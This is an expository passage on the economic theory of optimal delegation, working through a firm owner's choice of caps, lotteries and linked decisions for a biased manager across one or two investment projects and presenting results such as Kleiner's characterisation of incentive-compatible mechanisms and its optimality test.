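# Optimal delegation of several decisions to a better-informed agent, with and without lotteries

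## The delegation problem and the case of a single decision

In economic theory, a delegation problem arises when one party, the principal, has the authority to make a decision and another, the agent, has the information needed to make it well. The two want somewhat different things, and the principal cannot pay the agent to do as she would like. But she can limit his choices, and the theory of optimal delegation is the study of which limits serve her best. Economists have used it to explain why firms cap what managers may spend, why regulators set price ceilings, and why trade agreements set a maximum tariff and let the importing country choose the actual rate.

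Most of this work deals with a single decision, such as a price, a budget or a tariff, but real managers and agencies usually face several. Kleiner (2026), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, studies a principal who must make several decisions at once with the help of one informed agent. This section starts with the single decision because its solution has a flaw that can be fixed only by adding a second decision.

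### An owner, a manager and two projects

Suppose the owner of a firm has hired a manager to run two investment projects. The manager has studied demand, costs and the available staff, but the owner has not. Two numbers, s₁ and s₂, one for each project, summarize what the manager knows. Together they form the *state*, s, which economists also call the agent's *type*. The *action*, a, is the pair of investment levels that the firm ends up with.

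We measure the state in units of investment, so s₁ is the amount the manager would choose to put into the first project. The manager enjoys running large projects, but the owner pays for them, so she would invest less. Her ideal amounts are s₁ − β in the first project and s₂ − β in the second, where β is the *bias*. If β is 1/4 and the state is (0.7, 0.4), the manager wants to invest (0.7, 0.4) and the owner wants to invest (0.45, 0.15). She knows β and the distribution of s, but not s itself. All amounts are relative to a baseline, so a negative action means investing less than the baseline.

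Each party loses half the squared distance between the action and his or her own ideal. The manager's payoff is therefore −½‖a − s‖², where ‖·‖ is ordinary distance. Multiplied out, this becomes

a·s − ½‖a‖² − ½‖s‖²,

with a·s short for a₁s₁ + a₂s₂. The manager cannot influence the last term, so dropping it changes none of his choices, and a·s − ½‖a‖² remains. For any fixed action this payoff is linear in the state, which turns out to make the whole problem tractable. Kleiner keeps that linearity and allows any strictly concave function of the action in place of −½‖a‖², but the quadratic form carries most of the examples.

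If the owner draws the action at random, the quadratic form makes each party's expected loss equal to half the squared distance from the average action to that party's ideal, plus half the variance. Risk therefore hurts both parties by the same amount in every state.

The owner moves first, announcing a binding rule for how she will settle the investments before the manager tells her anything. Without this commitment, she would struggle to get his information. Suppose she asked for s₁ and then did as she pleased. A manager who truthfully reported 0.7 would get 0.45, so he would report 0.95 instead. She would expect this and discount his figure further, and his reports would soon mean very little. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, describe delegation as a game of "cheap talk" (costless messages) in which the listener moves first and commits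 to a response to every message. Commitment never hurts the listener because, as Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) point out in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, a binding rule can reproduce any outcome that non-binding communication can reach.

The problem would be easy if the owner could charge the manager β for every unit he invested in a project. He would then choose a₁ to maximise −½(a₁ − s₁)² − βa₁. The solution is a₁ = s₁ − β, which is her ideal in every state, and she could return the expected proceeds to him as a fixed salary. Delegation theory studies situations in which no such charge is possible. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, give the example of a regulator and a monopolist, where legal rules may forbid payments that depend on what the firm does or reports. The law restricts such payments in politics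 too, and elsewhere people may consider them improper. The theory allows a fixed salary and excludes only payments that vary with the report or the action.

### From reports to permitted actions

The owner could collect the manager's information in many ways, such as asking for memos, holding several rounds of talks, or sending a questionnaire with follow-up questions. A result called the revelation principle lets her ignore nearly all of these methods.

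Suppose the manager responds to any given arrangement in the way that suits him best. In state (0.7, 0.4) he sends certain memos, which lead to a certain action, and in state (0.2, 0.9) he sends other memos, which lead to another. The owner could instead give him a form on which to report the state, and then carry out the action that his memos in the reported state would have led to. If he could gain by reporting (0.2, 0.9) when the true state is (0.7, 0.4), he could also have gained under the old arrangement by sending the memos that belong to (0.2, 0.9), and he would already have been doing so. He may therefore as well report the true state, and the outcome is then the same as before.

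The form is an example of a *direct mechanism*: a rule m that assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to each state the agent may report. A direct mechanism is *incentive compatible* if no agent gains by misreporting. In symbols, with u(a, s) for the agent's payoff from action a in state s,

u(m(s), s) ≥ u(m(s′), s) for all states s and s′.

By the revelation principle, the owner loses nothing if she searches only among these mechanisms. The argument depends heavily on her commitment, since the manager tells the truth because he knows exactly what she will do with it. If the decision-maker can disregard the outcome, as with the mediators that Goltsman and colleagues study, she must also want to follow the mechanism's recommendation once she has heard it.

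A *deterministic* mechanism assigns a sure action to each report, and a *stochastic* one may assign a lottery. The actions that a deterministic mechanism assigns to at least one report form a list, A. By choosing what to report, the manager can obtain any action in A and no other. Incentive compatibility means that telling the truth gets him the action in A that is best for him. The owner can therefore replace the reporting form with the list A and let him pick any action on it. Conversely, if the manager is given any list from which a best choice always exists, the rule that carries out, in each state, what he would pick in that state is incentive compatible.

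Such a list is a *delegation set*. It may be an interval of investment levels, a few separate points, or, with two projects, a region of the plane. The owner never has to be told the state. Anesi and Seidmann find the same structure in jury trials. Jurors who lean towards some conviction may settle on a lesser charge when the evidence for a serious one is unclear. The judge cannot observe how they interpret the evidence and cannot pay them, but can restrict their verdicts by telling them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that particular offence.

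### One decision, worked in full

Now suppose there is one project. The state s is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The manager wants s and the owner wants s − β.

He always wants to invest too much, so the natural restriction is a cap c on his investment. He then invests s in states below c, and c in states above it, where he would like to invest more than the rule permits.

To find the best cap, imagine raising it a little. Nothing changes in the states below c. In all the states above c the investment goes up by the same small amount, and the owner gains from this if her ideal, averaged over those states, is higher than c. She loses if it is lower. At the best cap the two are equal:

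c = (average of the capped states) − β.

Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, state this condition for a wider class of distributions and payoffs: the cap is the action the principal would choose herself if she knew only that the state was at least that high. With a uniform state, the average of the states between c and 1 is (1 + c)/2. Setting c = (1 + c)/2 − β gives

c = 1 − 2β.

For any lower cap, her average ideal is above the cap, and for any higher cap short of 1, it is below the cap, so this cap minimizes her loss.

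The formula works as long as β is below 1/2. At β = 1/2 the cap reaches 0, the bottom of the range, so every state is capped. For this and any larger β, the average of the capped states is 1/2, and her best choice is the fixed action 1/2 − β. She decides without consulting the manager because she has no profitable way to use what he knows about the project.

Take β = 1/4, so that the best cap is 1/2. Half the time the state is below 1/2. The manager then invests β more than the owner wants, which costs her β²/2 = 1/32. The other half of the time he invests 1/2 while her ideal ranges evenly from 1/4 to 3/4. Her ideal is on average exactly 1/2, so her expected loss there is half its variance. A uniform variable on an interval of width w has variance w²/12, which for w = 1/2 is 1/48, and half of that is 1/96. Altogether she loses

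½ · 1/32 + ½ · 1/96 = 1/64 + 1/192 = 1/48.

The cap leaves her with a smaller loss than either full discretion or none. With full discretion, he would overshoot by 1/4 in every state, and she would lose 1/32. With no discretion, she would fix the investment at 1/4, her average ideal, and lose 1/24, half the variance of a variable uniform on an interval of length 1.

For any bias β below 1/2, the same steps show that her loss is β²/2 − 2β³/3 with the best cap, β²/2 with full discretion, and 1/24 with a fixed action.

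| Bias β | Best cap | Loss with best cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with no discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.0043 | 0.0050 | 0.0417 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.0208 | 0.0313 | 0.0417 |
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.0373 | 0.0800 | 0.0417 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.0417 | 0.1250 | 0.0417 |

An owner who could only trust the manager completely or ignore him would ignore him once the bias exceeded about 0.29. At a bias of 0.4, a cap still lets the owner use a little of what the manager knows.

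When β = 1/4, the cap of 0.5 keeps investment below what both the manager and the owner want in every state above 3/4. At s = 0.9, for example, the manager wants to invest 0.9 and the owner wants 0.65. But adding the option of investing exactly 3/4 raises the owner's loss from about 0.021 to about 0.027, because the manager would use it too often. He prefers 3/4 to 1/2 in every state above 5/8, whereas she prefers it only above 7/8.

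She could try to make the option less attractive by adding risk. Suppose that a manager who asks for more than 1/2 gets a coin flip between roughly 0.40 and 1.10. The average is still 3/4, but the variance is now 1/8, which is just enough to deter him in every state below 7/8. He now asks for more only when she would want him to have it. But the variance lowers her payoff by 1/16 each time, which is more than she gains from moving the average investment from 1/2 to 3/4, since that gain is at most 1/32, even in the highest state.

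Goltsman and colleagues proved that no incentive-compatible mechanism, with or without lotteries, does better than the capped rule in this uniform example. (They measure the state by the principal's ideal action, so their cap of 1 − β is the same as 1 − 2β here.) The result was not obvious, because lotteries loosen the incentive constraints, as the coin flip shows. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, had already found that the same rule is best among deterministic mechanisms.

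The result that the manager gets exactly what he wants below the cap depends on there being a continuum of states. Suppose the state could only be 0 or 1, again with β = 1/4. The owner's ideal actions are −1/4 and 3/4, and she can offer just those two. In state 0 the manager's ideal is 1/4 away from the first and 3/4 away from the second, so he picks the first. In state 1 he picks the second, so the owner gets her ideal action in both states. With evenly spaced states, this works as long as the bias is no more than half the spacing, so for a given bias it fails once the states are close enough together. Anesi and Seidmann show that for any finite number of equally likely, evenly spaced states, the agent never gets his own ideal action under the best delegation set. The theory of several decisions assumes a continuum of states, as does most of the theory of one decision.

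### How the one-decision theory grew

Bengt Holmström posed the delegation problem in 1977 and published on it again in 1984, in *On The Theory of Delegation*. According to Amador and Bagwell, he gave conditions under which a best delegation set exists, found the best interval in several examples, and proved for one quadratic example that an interval beats every other compact set. Melumad and Shibano let the bias vary with the state and found that with enough disagreement the best rule is discontinuous, so a small change in the state can make the action jump. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, solved the quadratic problem for general distributions and any bias that varies continuously with the state, and found exactly when an interval is best. Amador and Bagwell then went beyond quadratic payoffs and allowed for *money burning*, a burden imposed on the agent that benefits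 nobody, such as extra paperwork for anyone who wants an exception.

Amador and Bagwell applied their results to trade agreements. A government knows its own political pressures and picks its tariff from those the agreement permits. Under Amador and Bagwell's conditions, the best agreement is a tariff cap with no paperwork. Members of the World Trade Organization do negotiate maximum tariffs, and they often charge less than the maximum, as the theory predicts for governments under mild pressure.

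The cap is therefore optimal well beyond the uniform example, provided the bias and the distribution of states meet certain conditions. All of this work orders actions along a line, from low to high. With two projects there is no such line, so "up to a cap" no longer specifies which combinations the manager may choose.

### What changes with several decisions

The owner of two projects could apply the one-decision answer to each project, which is *separate delegation*. If the two states are independent and uniform and β is 1/4, she caps each investment at 1/2 and loses 1/48 on each project. Each cap has the same defect as the cap on a single decision.

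But with two projects, she can bargain. Suppose the state is (0.9, 0.2), so both of them want to invest more than 1/2 in the first project. She can't simply grant a request for more, because he would make the same request in state (0.6, 0.2), when she would want only 0.35. She can, however, let him exceed 1/2 in the first project on condition that he accepts less in the second. Making his options in one decision depend on his choice in another is called *linking*. It may help here because a bias common to both projects cancels out of the difference between them, since both he and she want to invest s₁ − s₂ more in the first project than in the second. Kleiner shows that in the uniform example linking benefits her at every bias, even above 1/2, where separate delegation leaves the manager no discretion. The first question with several decisions is whether to link them, and on what terms.

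The other question is whether to randomise. With one project, the coin flip sorted the manager's requests correctly, but the harm outweighed this benefit because the risk fell on the same decision the owner was trying to improve. With several decisions, she can randomise one to discipline his choice in another, and she may care about some more than others.

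## Which mechanisms the agent will answer truthfully

Any list of options from which the manager can always pick a best one gives the owner an incentive-compatible mechanism. The options may be sure investments or lotteries, and a list may contain any number of them in any combination, so the owner cannot compare all the lists one by one. Kleiner first describes each mechanism by a single function, the manager's payoff in each state. The functions that can arise in this way are exactly the convex functions that stay below a fixed ceiling.

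### The agent's payoff as a function of the state

Kleiner gives the agent the payoff

u_A(a, s) = a·s + b(a),

where b is strictly concave: its value at the average of two different actions is higher than the average of its values at those actions. With b(a) = −½‖a‖², this is the manager's quadratic payoff. Because it leaves out the term −½‖s‖², a manager who gets exactly what he wants has a payoff of ½‖s‖² instead of 0.

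The *full-discretion payoff* is the most the agent could get in state s if he could choose any action:

h(s) = the maximum of a·s + b(a) over all actions a.

The *indirect utility* U(s) is the manager's payoff in state s from a particular mechanism when he makes the report that is best for him. Suppose the owner caps a single investment at 1/2. Then U(s) is s²/2 in states below 1/2, where the manager gets the investment he prefers, and s/2 − 1/8 in states above 1/2. The graph of U follows the parabola h up to 1/2 and is a straight line after that.

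Lotteries fit into the same picture. A lottery with average action x gives the agent x·s plus the expected value of b. Because b is concave, that expected value is b(x) minus some amount r ≥ 0, so

expected payoff = x·s + b(x) − r.

The number r is the agent's loss from risk. With the quadratic payoff, r is half the sum of the decisions' variances. Plotted against the state, each option is a straight line, or a plane if there are two decisions. Its slope is the average action, and risk lowers the line or plane without changing its slope.

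### Lemma 1 and its proof

By Kleiner's Lemma 1, a function U is the indirect utility of some incentive-compatible mechanism if and only if U is convex and U(s) ≤ h(s) for every s, including lists of numbers that could never occur as states.

The proof of the first half starts with a mechanism and the list of lotteries it offers. In each state the agent takes the lottery whose plane is highest there, so U is the upper edge of a family of planes. This makes U convex. At the midpoint between two states, the highest plane equals the average of its values at the two ends. U is at least as high as that plane at each end, so U at the midpoint is at most the average of U at the ends. The ceiling holds because no lottery can give the agent more than his favourite sure action does. Both arguments also apply to an imaginary agent whose state lies outside the possible range.

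The second half builds a mechanism from a function. Take any convex U below h and pick a state s. Convexity guarantees a plane that touches U at s and nowhere rises above it. Call its slope x. Its height in state t is

T(t) = U(s) + x·(t − s).

When the agent reports s, the mechanism should give him the plane T, so his average action must be x. Taking x for certain would give him the plane x·t + b(x), which is parallel to T. If T lies below this plane, adding risk to x can lower his payoff to T. If T lies above it, no lottery with average x can reach T, because risk never raises his payoff.

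The ceiling rules out the bad case. In some state the action x is the agent's ideal (with quadratic payoffs, that is the state x itself), and there the sure plane touches h. But T lies below U, and U lies below h, so T cannot be above the sure plane in that state. Since the planes are parallel, it is not above it anywhere. The gap between them is

r = b(x) + x·s − U(s) ≥ 0.

The owner now replaces x with a coin flip between two actions equally far from x, one on each side. As the distance between them grows, the loss from the risk rises continuously from zero without limit, so at some distance it equals r. With quadratic payoffs, the coin flip needs a variance of 2r.

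The principal does the same for every state. An agent who truthfully reports s gets T(s) = U(s). An agent in state t who falsely reports s gets T(t), which is at most U(t), the payoff he would get from telling the truth. The mechanism is therefore incentive compatible, and it gives the agent exactly U(t) in every state t.

The construction fixes the average action and the loss from the risk, but not the direction in which the coin flip moves the action. With two projects, the owner could put all the variance on the second even if she uses that variance to discourage requests about the first.

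### Risk as a price

Take one decision with the quadratic payoff, so h(s) = s²/2, and consider the line 0.5s − 0.2. The gap between h and the line is

s²/2 − 0.5s + 0.2 = ½(s − 0.5)² + 0.075,

which is never less than 0.075, so the line lies strictly below the ceiling. Its slope means that the average action must be 0.5. The sure action 0.5 gives the manager 0.5s − 0.125, which is 0.075 too much in every state. A variance of 0.15 takes away exactly that amount. An even chance of investing about 0.11 or 0.89 will do.

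If the owner could charge money, she could get the same line by offering a sure investment of 0.5 for a fee of 0.075. The manager would behave identically, because risk lowers his payoff by the same amount in every state, as a fee would. The coin flip between 0.40 and 1.10 deterred him as much as a fee of 1/16 would have.

Unlike a payment, risk imposed on the manager benefits nobody, and with quadratic losses it hurts the owner as much as it hurts him. Since variance cannot be negative, risk can only lower the manager's payoff, which is why the ceiling h exists. If the owner could make payments in both directions, every convex U would be feasible.

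### States that cannot occur

U must stay below h even in impossible states, because a check confined to the possible states can miss a payoff that no lottery can deliver. Suppose that the state always lies between 0 and 1, and the owner would like the manager's payoff to be 2s − 1.6. This line is below the ceiling, s²/2, throughout that range. At s = 1, for instance, the line is at 0.4 and the ceiling is at 0.5. But the line's slope requires an average investment of 2, and even a sure investment of 2 gives the manager only 2s − 2. A lottery with that average would need a variance of −0.8 to give him 2s − 1.6, which is impossible. Checking s = 2 reveals the problem, because the line is at 2.4 there and the ceiling is at 2.

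With quadratic payoffs, the problem arises only when some average action lies outside the range of possible states. The owner can't simply exclude such actions, because in the lowest states she wants to invest less than any manager would.

For a single decision, Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2021) handle the same difficulty in *Extreme Points and Majorization* by extending the interval of states. They consider only mechanisms that do at least as well for the principal as every fixed lottery, since she can discard the others. They add two deterministic actions to each mechanism, so extreme that no real agent would choose them, and assign them to imaginary agents at the ends of the longer interval. For uniformly distributed states and β = 1/4, their formula extends the interval from [0, 1] to roughly [−1.81, 2.81].

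On the longer interval, a rule is incentive compatible for some amount of risk if its average action never falls as the state rises and the total of its average actions from the left end to any state s never exceeds the total of the agent's ideal actions over the same states. The two totals must be equal at the right end. Their difference at s is h(s) − U(s), so the condition at each s is the same ceiling as before, U(s) ≤ h(s). An earlier description by Kováč and Mylovanov required separately that variances not be negative, but the comparison of totals already ensures this.

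### Mixing two mechanisms

Suppose the owner can't decide between giving the manager full discretion over one project and fixing the investment at 0. Compromising by investing half of what the manager reports would give him a reason to lie. In state 0.4, he would get an investment of 0.2 by telling the truth, but the 0.4 he wants by reporting 0.8.

She can, however, toss a coin after hearing his report, investing what he reported if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. His report matters only after heads, so he has every reason to be honest. His average investment is still s/2, but the variance is s²/4, so exaggerating exposes him to more risk. His payoff is

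U(s) = ½ · s²/2 + ½ · 0 = s²/4,

the average of his payoffs under the two original rules.

The same trick works for any pair of mechanisms and any coin, fair or not. The lemma implies the same result without the coin, because a weighted average of two convex functions below h is also convex and below h. The feasible functions therefore form a convex set. Since the owner's expected payoff is linear in U, a mechanism that no small feasible change can improve is optimal.

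Deterministic mechanisms do not form a convex set. A sure action has r = 0, so every plane in the family must touch h somewhere, and averaging two such families usually produces planes that do not. For example, U = s²/4 has slope s/2, so a deterministic mechanism would have to give the manager the sure action s/2, but that action would give him 3s²/8. An owner limited to sure actions can therefore reach a rule that no small change improves but that is still far from the best one.

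### What rests on the affine payoff

For any fixed action, the payoff a·s + b(a) is an affine function of the state, meaning linear plus a constant. The proof would fail without this property. Suppose the manager's loss were the distance from his ideal investment instead of the squared distance. With two projects, offer him the sure investment (0, 0.5) or a coin flip between (1, 0) and (−1, 0). In state (0, 0), the sure option is 0.5 away from his ideal and both outcomes of the flip are 1 away, so he takes the sure option. In state (3, 0), the sure option is about 3.04 away, while the flip puts him either 2 or 4 away, 3 on average, so he takes the flip. By symmetry, he also takes it in state (−3, 0). If his loss were half the squared distance, he would prefer the sure option by 0.375 in all three states.

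The risk in this flip lowers his payoff a lot at (0, 0) and not at all at (3, 0), so it no longer acts like a fee. It also produces a menu from which he makes the same choice in two states and a different one halfway between them. *Convex Choice* (Kartik and Kleiner, 2024) studies payoffs for which this cannot happen. It defines an agent as having convex choice if, for every finite menu, the states in which he strictly prefers a given option form a convex set.

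Under convex choice, honesty can be checked locally, by comparing each state only with its immediate neighbours. Take three states in a row, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and ignore ties. Suppose no agent wants to imitate his immediate neighbour, but the agent in s₁ prefers the option meant for s₃ to the one meant for s₂. The agent in s₃ shares this preference because he does not want to imitate s₂. Convex choice then implies that the agent in s₂, which is between them, also prefers the option meant for s₃ to his own, which contradicts the assumption. The agent in s₁ therefore prefers the option for s₂ to the one for s₃, and his own to both. Repeating the argument rules out lies at any distance. Kartik and Kleiner prove that convex choice, together with a mild condition on ties, is also necessary for local checks to suffice on every straight line of states.

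Suppose the manager who dislikes plain distance faces only the states on the line from (−3, 0) to (3, 0). The mechanism gives him whichever option he prefers in the left half and the sure option from the midpoint onwards. No small lie ever helps him, but in state (3, 0) he gains by reporting (−3, 0).

Many payoffs have convex choice over sure actions, including any that fall with ordinary distance from the ideal action. Far fewer have it over lotteries. Kartik and Kleiner study payoffs for which a straight boundary separates the states where the agent prefers one lottery from those where the agent prefers another. They assume that payoffs vary smoothly with the state, that every list of numbers is a possible state, and that no agent is indifferent among all actions. Then either one weighted sum of the state's components determines the agent's preferences, or an affine payoff can represent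 them. A second theorem gives the affine form without requiring every list of numbers to be a possible state, provided that payoffs are varied enough and all agents prefer one particular action to another. Among payoffs based on distance in several dimensions, essentially only quadratic loss, with or without weights on the decisions, has convex choice over lotteries.

The quadratic payoff is therefore more than a convenience. The theorem suggests that a simple list of all incentive-compatible mechanisms will rarely exist for other payoffs. This does not make such payoffs impossible to handle, and Kartik and Kleiner point to work that studies how a monopolist should bundle goods without using such a list.

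### The link to persuasion, and why it breaks

With a single decision, the same mathematics also solves problems of *persuasion*, in which the principal controls what the agent knows instead of what he may do. For example, a school that knows how able its students are chooses how finely to grade them, and employers act on the grades as they like. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, proved that choosing a set of permitted decisions is equivalent to choosing a grading scale that either reveals the state (here, a student's ability) or groups it with neighbouring states.

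This is because the slope of U is the average action, which rises from the bottom end of the stretched interval to the top. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the slope has the form of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of cases at or below each value. If we treat it as the distribution of employers' estimates of ability, the requirement that U lie below h and meet it at both ends is exactly the condition for some grading policy to produce these estimates when ability is uniform on the interval.

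A gap in the permitted actions corresponds to a group of students who share a grade. Suppose the interval is [0, 1] and the owner forbids investments between 0.2 and 0.8. The manager jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 when the state passes 0.5, so the corresponding distribution puts probability 0.6 on 0.5. The matching school reveals ability below 0.2 and above 0.8 and gives everyone in between the same grade. That group contains 60 per cent of students, and employers estimate their ability at 0.5.

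If the owner offers a lottery inside the gap, the manager's average action jumps twice, which corresponds to the school giving two different grades at random within the group. Kleiner and colleagues used this correspondence to extend the equivalence to randomised rules with quadratic losses. They also showed that the owner never needs more than one lottery in each gap.

The two problems are equivalent only after decisions and states swap roles in both parties' payoffs. In an example by Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, the state is uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent wants to match it. If he learns only whether the state is above 1/3, he chooses 2/3 when it is and 1/6 when it isn't. If he knows the state but may choose only 1/6 or 2/3, he switches from 1/6 to 2/3 at their midpoint, 5/12, so the outcomes differ for states between 1/3 and 5/12.

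The published version, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2025), covers random mechanisms that preserve the order of states and drops that restriction when marginal payoffs are linear. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) notes that the two proofs yield slightly different equivalences. The stretched interval of Kleiner and colleagues depends on the bias, so changing the bias changes the distribution of ability in the persuasion problem. To compare biases, the 2022 paper instead fixes one interval long enough for every bias up to a given size.

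The translation between delegation and persuasion fails with two decisions because the slope of U is now a pair of numbers, one average action for each project, and so cannot be a cumulative distribution. The owner still chooses a convex function below a ceiling, while the school still chooses a distribution of estimates. *The Extreme Points of Fusions* (Kleiner, Moldovanu and colleagues, 2024) describes the school's options in several dimensions as the distributions that lie below the true one in the *convex order*, meaning that the average of every convex function is no higher under the estimates than under the true abilities. Convex functions are therefore used in persuasion only to check whether a distribution is allowed, whereas in delegation the principal chooses one.

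On a line, differentiating a convex function twice gives a nonnegative density, and every such density comes from a convex function. In the plane, the sum of U's second derivatives in the two coordinate directions is also a density, but a nonnegative sum does not guarantee that U is convex. For example, the function s₁² − ½s₂² has second derivatives 2 and −1, which add up to 1, but it bends downwards in the second direction.

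The two problems still share some geometry. If the school's best policy is unique and leads to finitely many estimates, and the school's payoff does not change too abruptly with the estimates, the policy pools students within the cells of a *power diagram*. A power diagram assigns each point to the site with the smallest squared distance after an adjustment specific to that site. A finite menu of lotteries divides the manager's states in the same way, because he picks the lottery that minimizes the squared distance from the state to the lottery's average, plus the lottery's variance. But a solution to one problem does not give a solution to the other, so recent progress on persuasion, such as the geometric description of all feasible estimates in *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* (2026), does not carry over directly to an owner with two projects.

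### Whether a best mechanism exists

The owner may know all the feasible mechanisms and still find that each can be improved on, so that none is best. James Mirrlees found such a case in employment contracts. By threatening ever harsher punishment for ever more extreme failures, an employer can get as close as she likes to the result she could achieve with full information, but no contract achieves exactly that result.

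Kadan, Reny and Swinkels (2011), in *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems*, exclude such cases by assuming that neither the agent's utility nor the principal's loss can fall without limit. Under further, mostly technical conditions, they prove that an optimal mechanism exists if the principal may randomise. To show why randomisation helps, they consider a bidder who bids 0 if the nth decimal of his valuation is even and 1 if it is odd. As n grows, his bids do not converge to a deterministic rule but come to resemble a coin flip, so allowing lotteries provides a limit that deterministic rules may lack. In the published version, Kadan, Reny and Swinkels (2017) add that an optimal mechanism often has to randomise.

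The theorem covers the manager's problem if his investments must stay within fixed bounds. Without bounds, a risky enough lottery can make his payoff arbitrarily low, so the assumption about his utility fails. Quadratic losses solve this problem when the possible states fill a bounded region. Risk hurts the owner as much as it hurts him, so she can discard every rule that gives him a very low average payoff. The remaining functions U cannot fall without limit inside the region. Any sequence of them has a subsequence that converges there, and the limit is also convex and below h, so some mechanism attains the owner's lowest possible loss.

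## How to tell whether a mechanism is optimal

A best mechanism exists, but the owner can't find it by comparing all the convex functions below h. Kleiner proves that a test can determine whether any single candidate is optimal. The test gives each state a weight, which measures how much the owner gains or loses when the manager's utility in that state rises. A candidate passes if these weights balance in a particular way within every group of states that receive the same lottery. A mechanism that passes is at least as good for the owner as any other, with or without lotteries, and one that fails can be improved.

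### The owner's payoff in terms of U

For this result the two parties' payoffs must have the same curvature. The principal's payoff is

u_P(a, s) = a·g(s) + b(a),

with the same function b as in the agent's payoff. The only difference is that g(s) replaces s, so the owner in state s ranks actions and lotteries just as a manager in state g(s) would. With quadratic losses, g(s) is her ideal action, which is s − β in each project. The assumption excludes an owner who cares more about one project than about the other.

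As in the proof of Lemma 1, the lottery meant for state s would give a manager in state t a payoff of U(s) + ∇U(s)·(t − s), where ∇U(s), the slope of U at s, is the average action. Setting t = g(s) gives the owner's payoff in state s:

U(s) + ∇U(s)·(g(s) − s).

With a constant bias, this is U(s) minus β times the total average investment. Her payoff rises one for one with the manager's utility and falls by β for every unit he invests.

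The formula doesn't depend on how the lottery produces its average and its risk, so all mechanisms with the same U are equally good for her. The formula and the constraints are both linear in U, so her problem is a linear program with infinitely many variables and constraints.

### Virtual values

The slopes in the formula are a nuisance, because changing U in one state also changes its slope nearby. Integration by parts removes them. With one project and a state uniform between 0 and 1, the average slope of U is simply U(1) − U(0), so the owner's expected payoff is

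∫₀¹ U(s) ds + βU(0) − βU(1).

Every state has a weight of 1 per unit of length, with an additional β at the lowest state and −β at the highest. For β = 1/4 and a cap of 1/2, the integral of U is 7/48, U(0) is 0 and U(1) is 3/8, so her payoff is 7/48 − 3/32 = 5/96. This leaves out the term ½(s − β)², which averages 7/96 under any rule. Subtracting 5/96 from 7/96 gives 1/48, the loss found earlier for this cap.

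These weights are the *virtual values*, ν(s). To see where −β comes from, suppose we raise U slightly around one state, ignoring for now that U has to stay convex. The higher utility is worth 1 to the owner. U also becomes steeper just below that state and less steep just above it, so average investment rises below and falls above. With a uniform state and a constant bias, these two effects cancel. At the top of the range there are no states above, so nothing offsets the higher investment, which lowers her payoff by β.

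If the density of states is f instead, the same calculation gives f(s) + βf′(s) in the interior, βf at the bottom and −βf at the top. The virtual value is therefore negative wherever the density falls steeply enough.

With several decisions, the divergence theorem does the work of integration by parts. The divergence of a vector field w, written div w, adds up how fast each component of w changes in its own direction: ∂w₁/∂s₁ + ∂w₂/∂s₂ in the plane. The theorem equates its integral over a region with the total flow of w out through the boundary. Let w(s) = (g(s) − s)f(s), and apply the theorem to U(s)w(s). The slopes of U disappear, and the owner's expected payoff becomes the integral of U(s)ν(s), with

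ν(s) = f(s) − div w(s) in the interior,

ν(s) = w(s)·n(s) on the boundary,

where n(s) is the arrow of length 1 that points straight out of the set of states at s. With two projects, the interior part is an integral over area and the boundary part an integral over length.

For two independent uniform states with the same bias in each, w is the constant (−β, −β), and its divergence is zero. On the east edge, where s₁ = 1, the outward arrow is (1, 0), so ν is −β. The other edges work the same way:

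| Part of the square | Virtual value |
|---|---|
| Interior | 1 |
| West and south edges (s₁ = 0 or s₂ = 0) | β |
| North and east edges (s₂ = 1 or s₁ = 1) | −β |

The weights add up to 1 for any distribution, because raising U by the same amount in every state raises the owner's payoff by that amount. The average of the states under these weights is always her average ideal action, which here is 1/2 − β in each project. Both facts are useful for checking a calculation.

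The method comes from the theory of pricing. Rochet and Choné (1998), in *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening*, studied a monopolist who sells products that differ in several qualities to buyers whose tastes she cannot observe. They used the divergence theorem to find how much profit she loses when a given buyer's utility rises, with separate weights for the interior and the boundary of the set of buyer types.

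### Kleiner's Theorem 1

The owner wants U to be as high as possible where ν is positive and as low as possible where it is negative. The ceiling h limits how high U can go, and convexity limits how low. In the square, for instance, she can't lower U along the north and east edges without also flattening it in the interior nearby. She therefore has to accept a lower U in some states with positive weight to keep it low in states with negative weight.

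Flattening U creates *pooling regions*. A pooling region Q is a maximal set of states on which U is affine, so all states in Q receive the same lottery. Because h is strictly convex and U never rises above it, U can touch h in at most one state of Q, denoted s\*. With quadratic losses, the whole region receives s\* as a sure action, and s\* may lie outside the range of states that can occur. If U stays strictly below h throughout Q, the region receives a genuine lottery.

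Write μ_Q for the virtual weights inside Q and m for their total. By Theorem 1, a feasible U is optimal if and only if, in every pooling region apart from a negligible collection,

m ≥ 0, and ∫ V dμ_Q ≤ m·V(s\*) for every convex function V.

If U does not touch h in Q, the right-hand side is 0. In the convex order, the weights in Q must lie below a point mass of size m at s\*, or below zero if there is no such state.

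Constant and linear functions and their negatives are all convex, so the inequality must hold with equality for them. For a constant V, this equality implies that a region with a genuine lottery has total weight zero. For a linear V, it implies that the weighted average of the states in Q is s\* whenever m is positive. With quadratic losses, the sure action for a group of states must therefore be the average of those states, weighted by their virtual values.

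If a region consists of a single state, the condition is that its weight isn't negative. Full discretion puts every state in its own region, so it is optimal only if ν is nowhere negative. In the uniform example, this fails for every positive bias. Regions with several states need some negative weight, because with only positive weights, the average of a strictly convex function over several states is larger than its value at the average state. In the uniform square, every region that covers more than one interior state must therefore extend to the north or east edge.

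Some pooling regions are line segments, which have no area, so their weights come from taking a thin band of neighbouring segments and shrinking its width to zero. If the segments fan out, the band is wider at the far end, and the states there get more weight. When U has a kink on the boundary, a state there could belong to several regions. Kleiner assigns it to the one whose plane governs U just inside the set of states.

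### Why passing the test is enough

Let V be the manager's indirect utility under any rival mechanism. In each pooling region,

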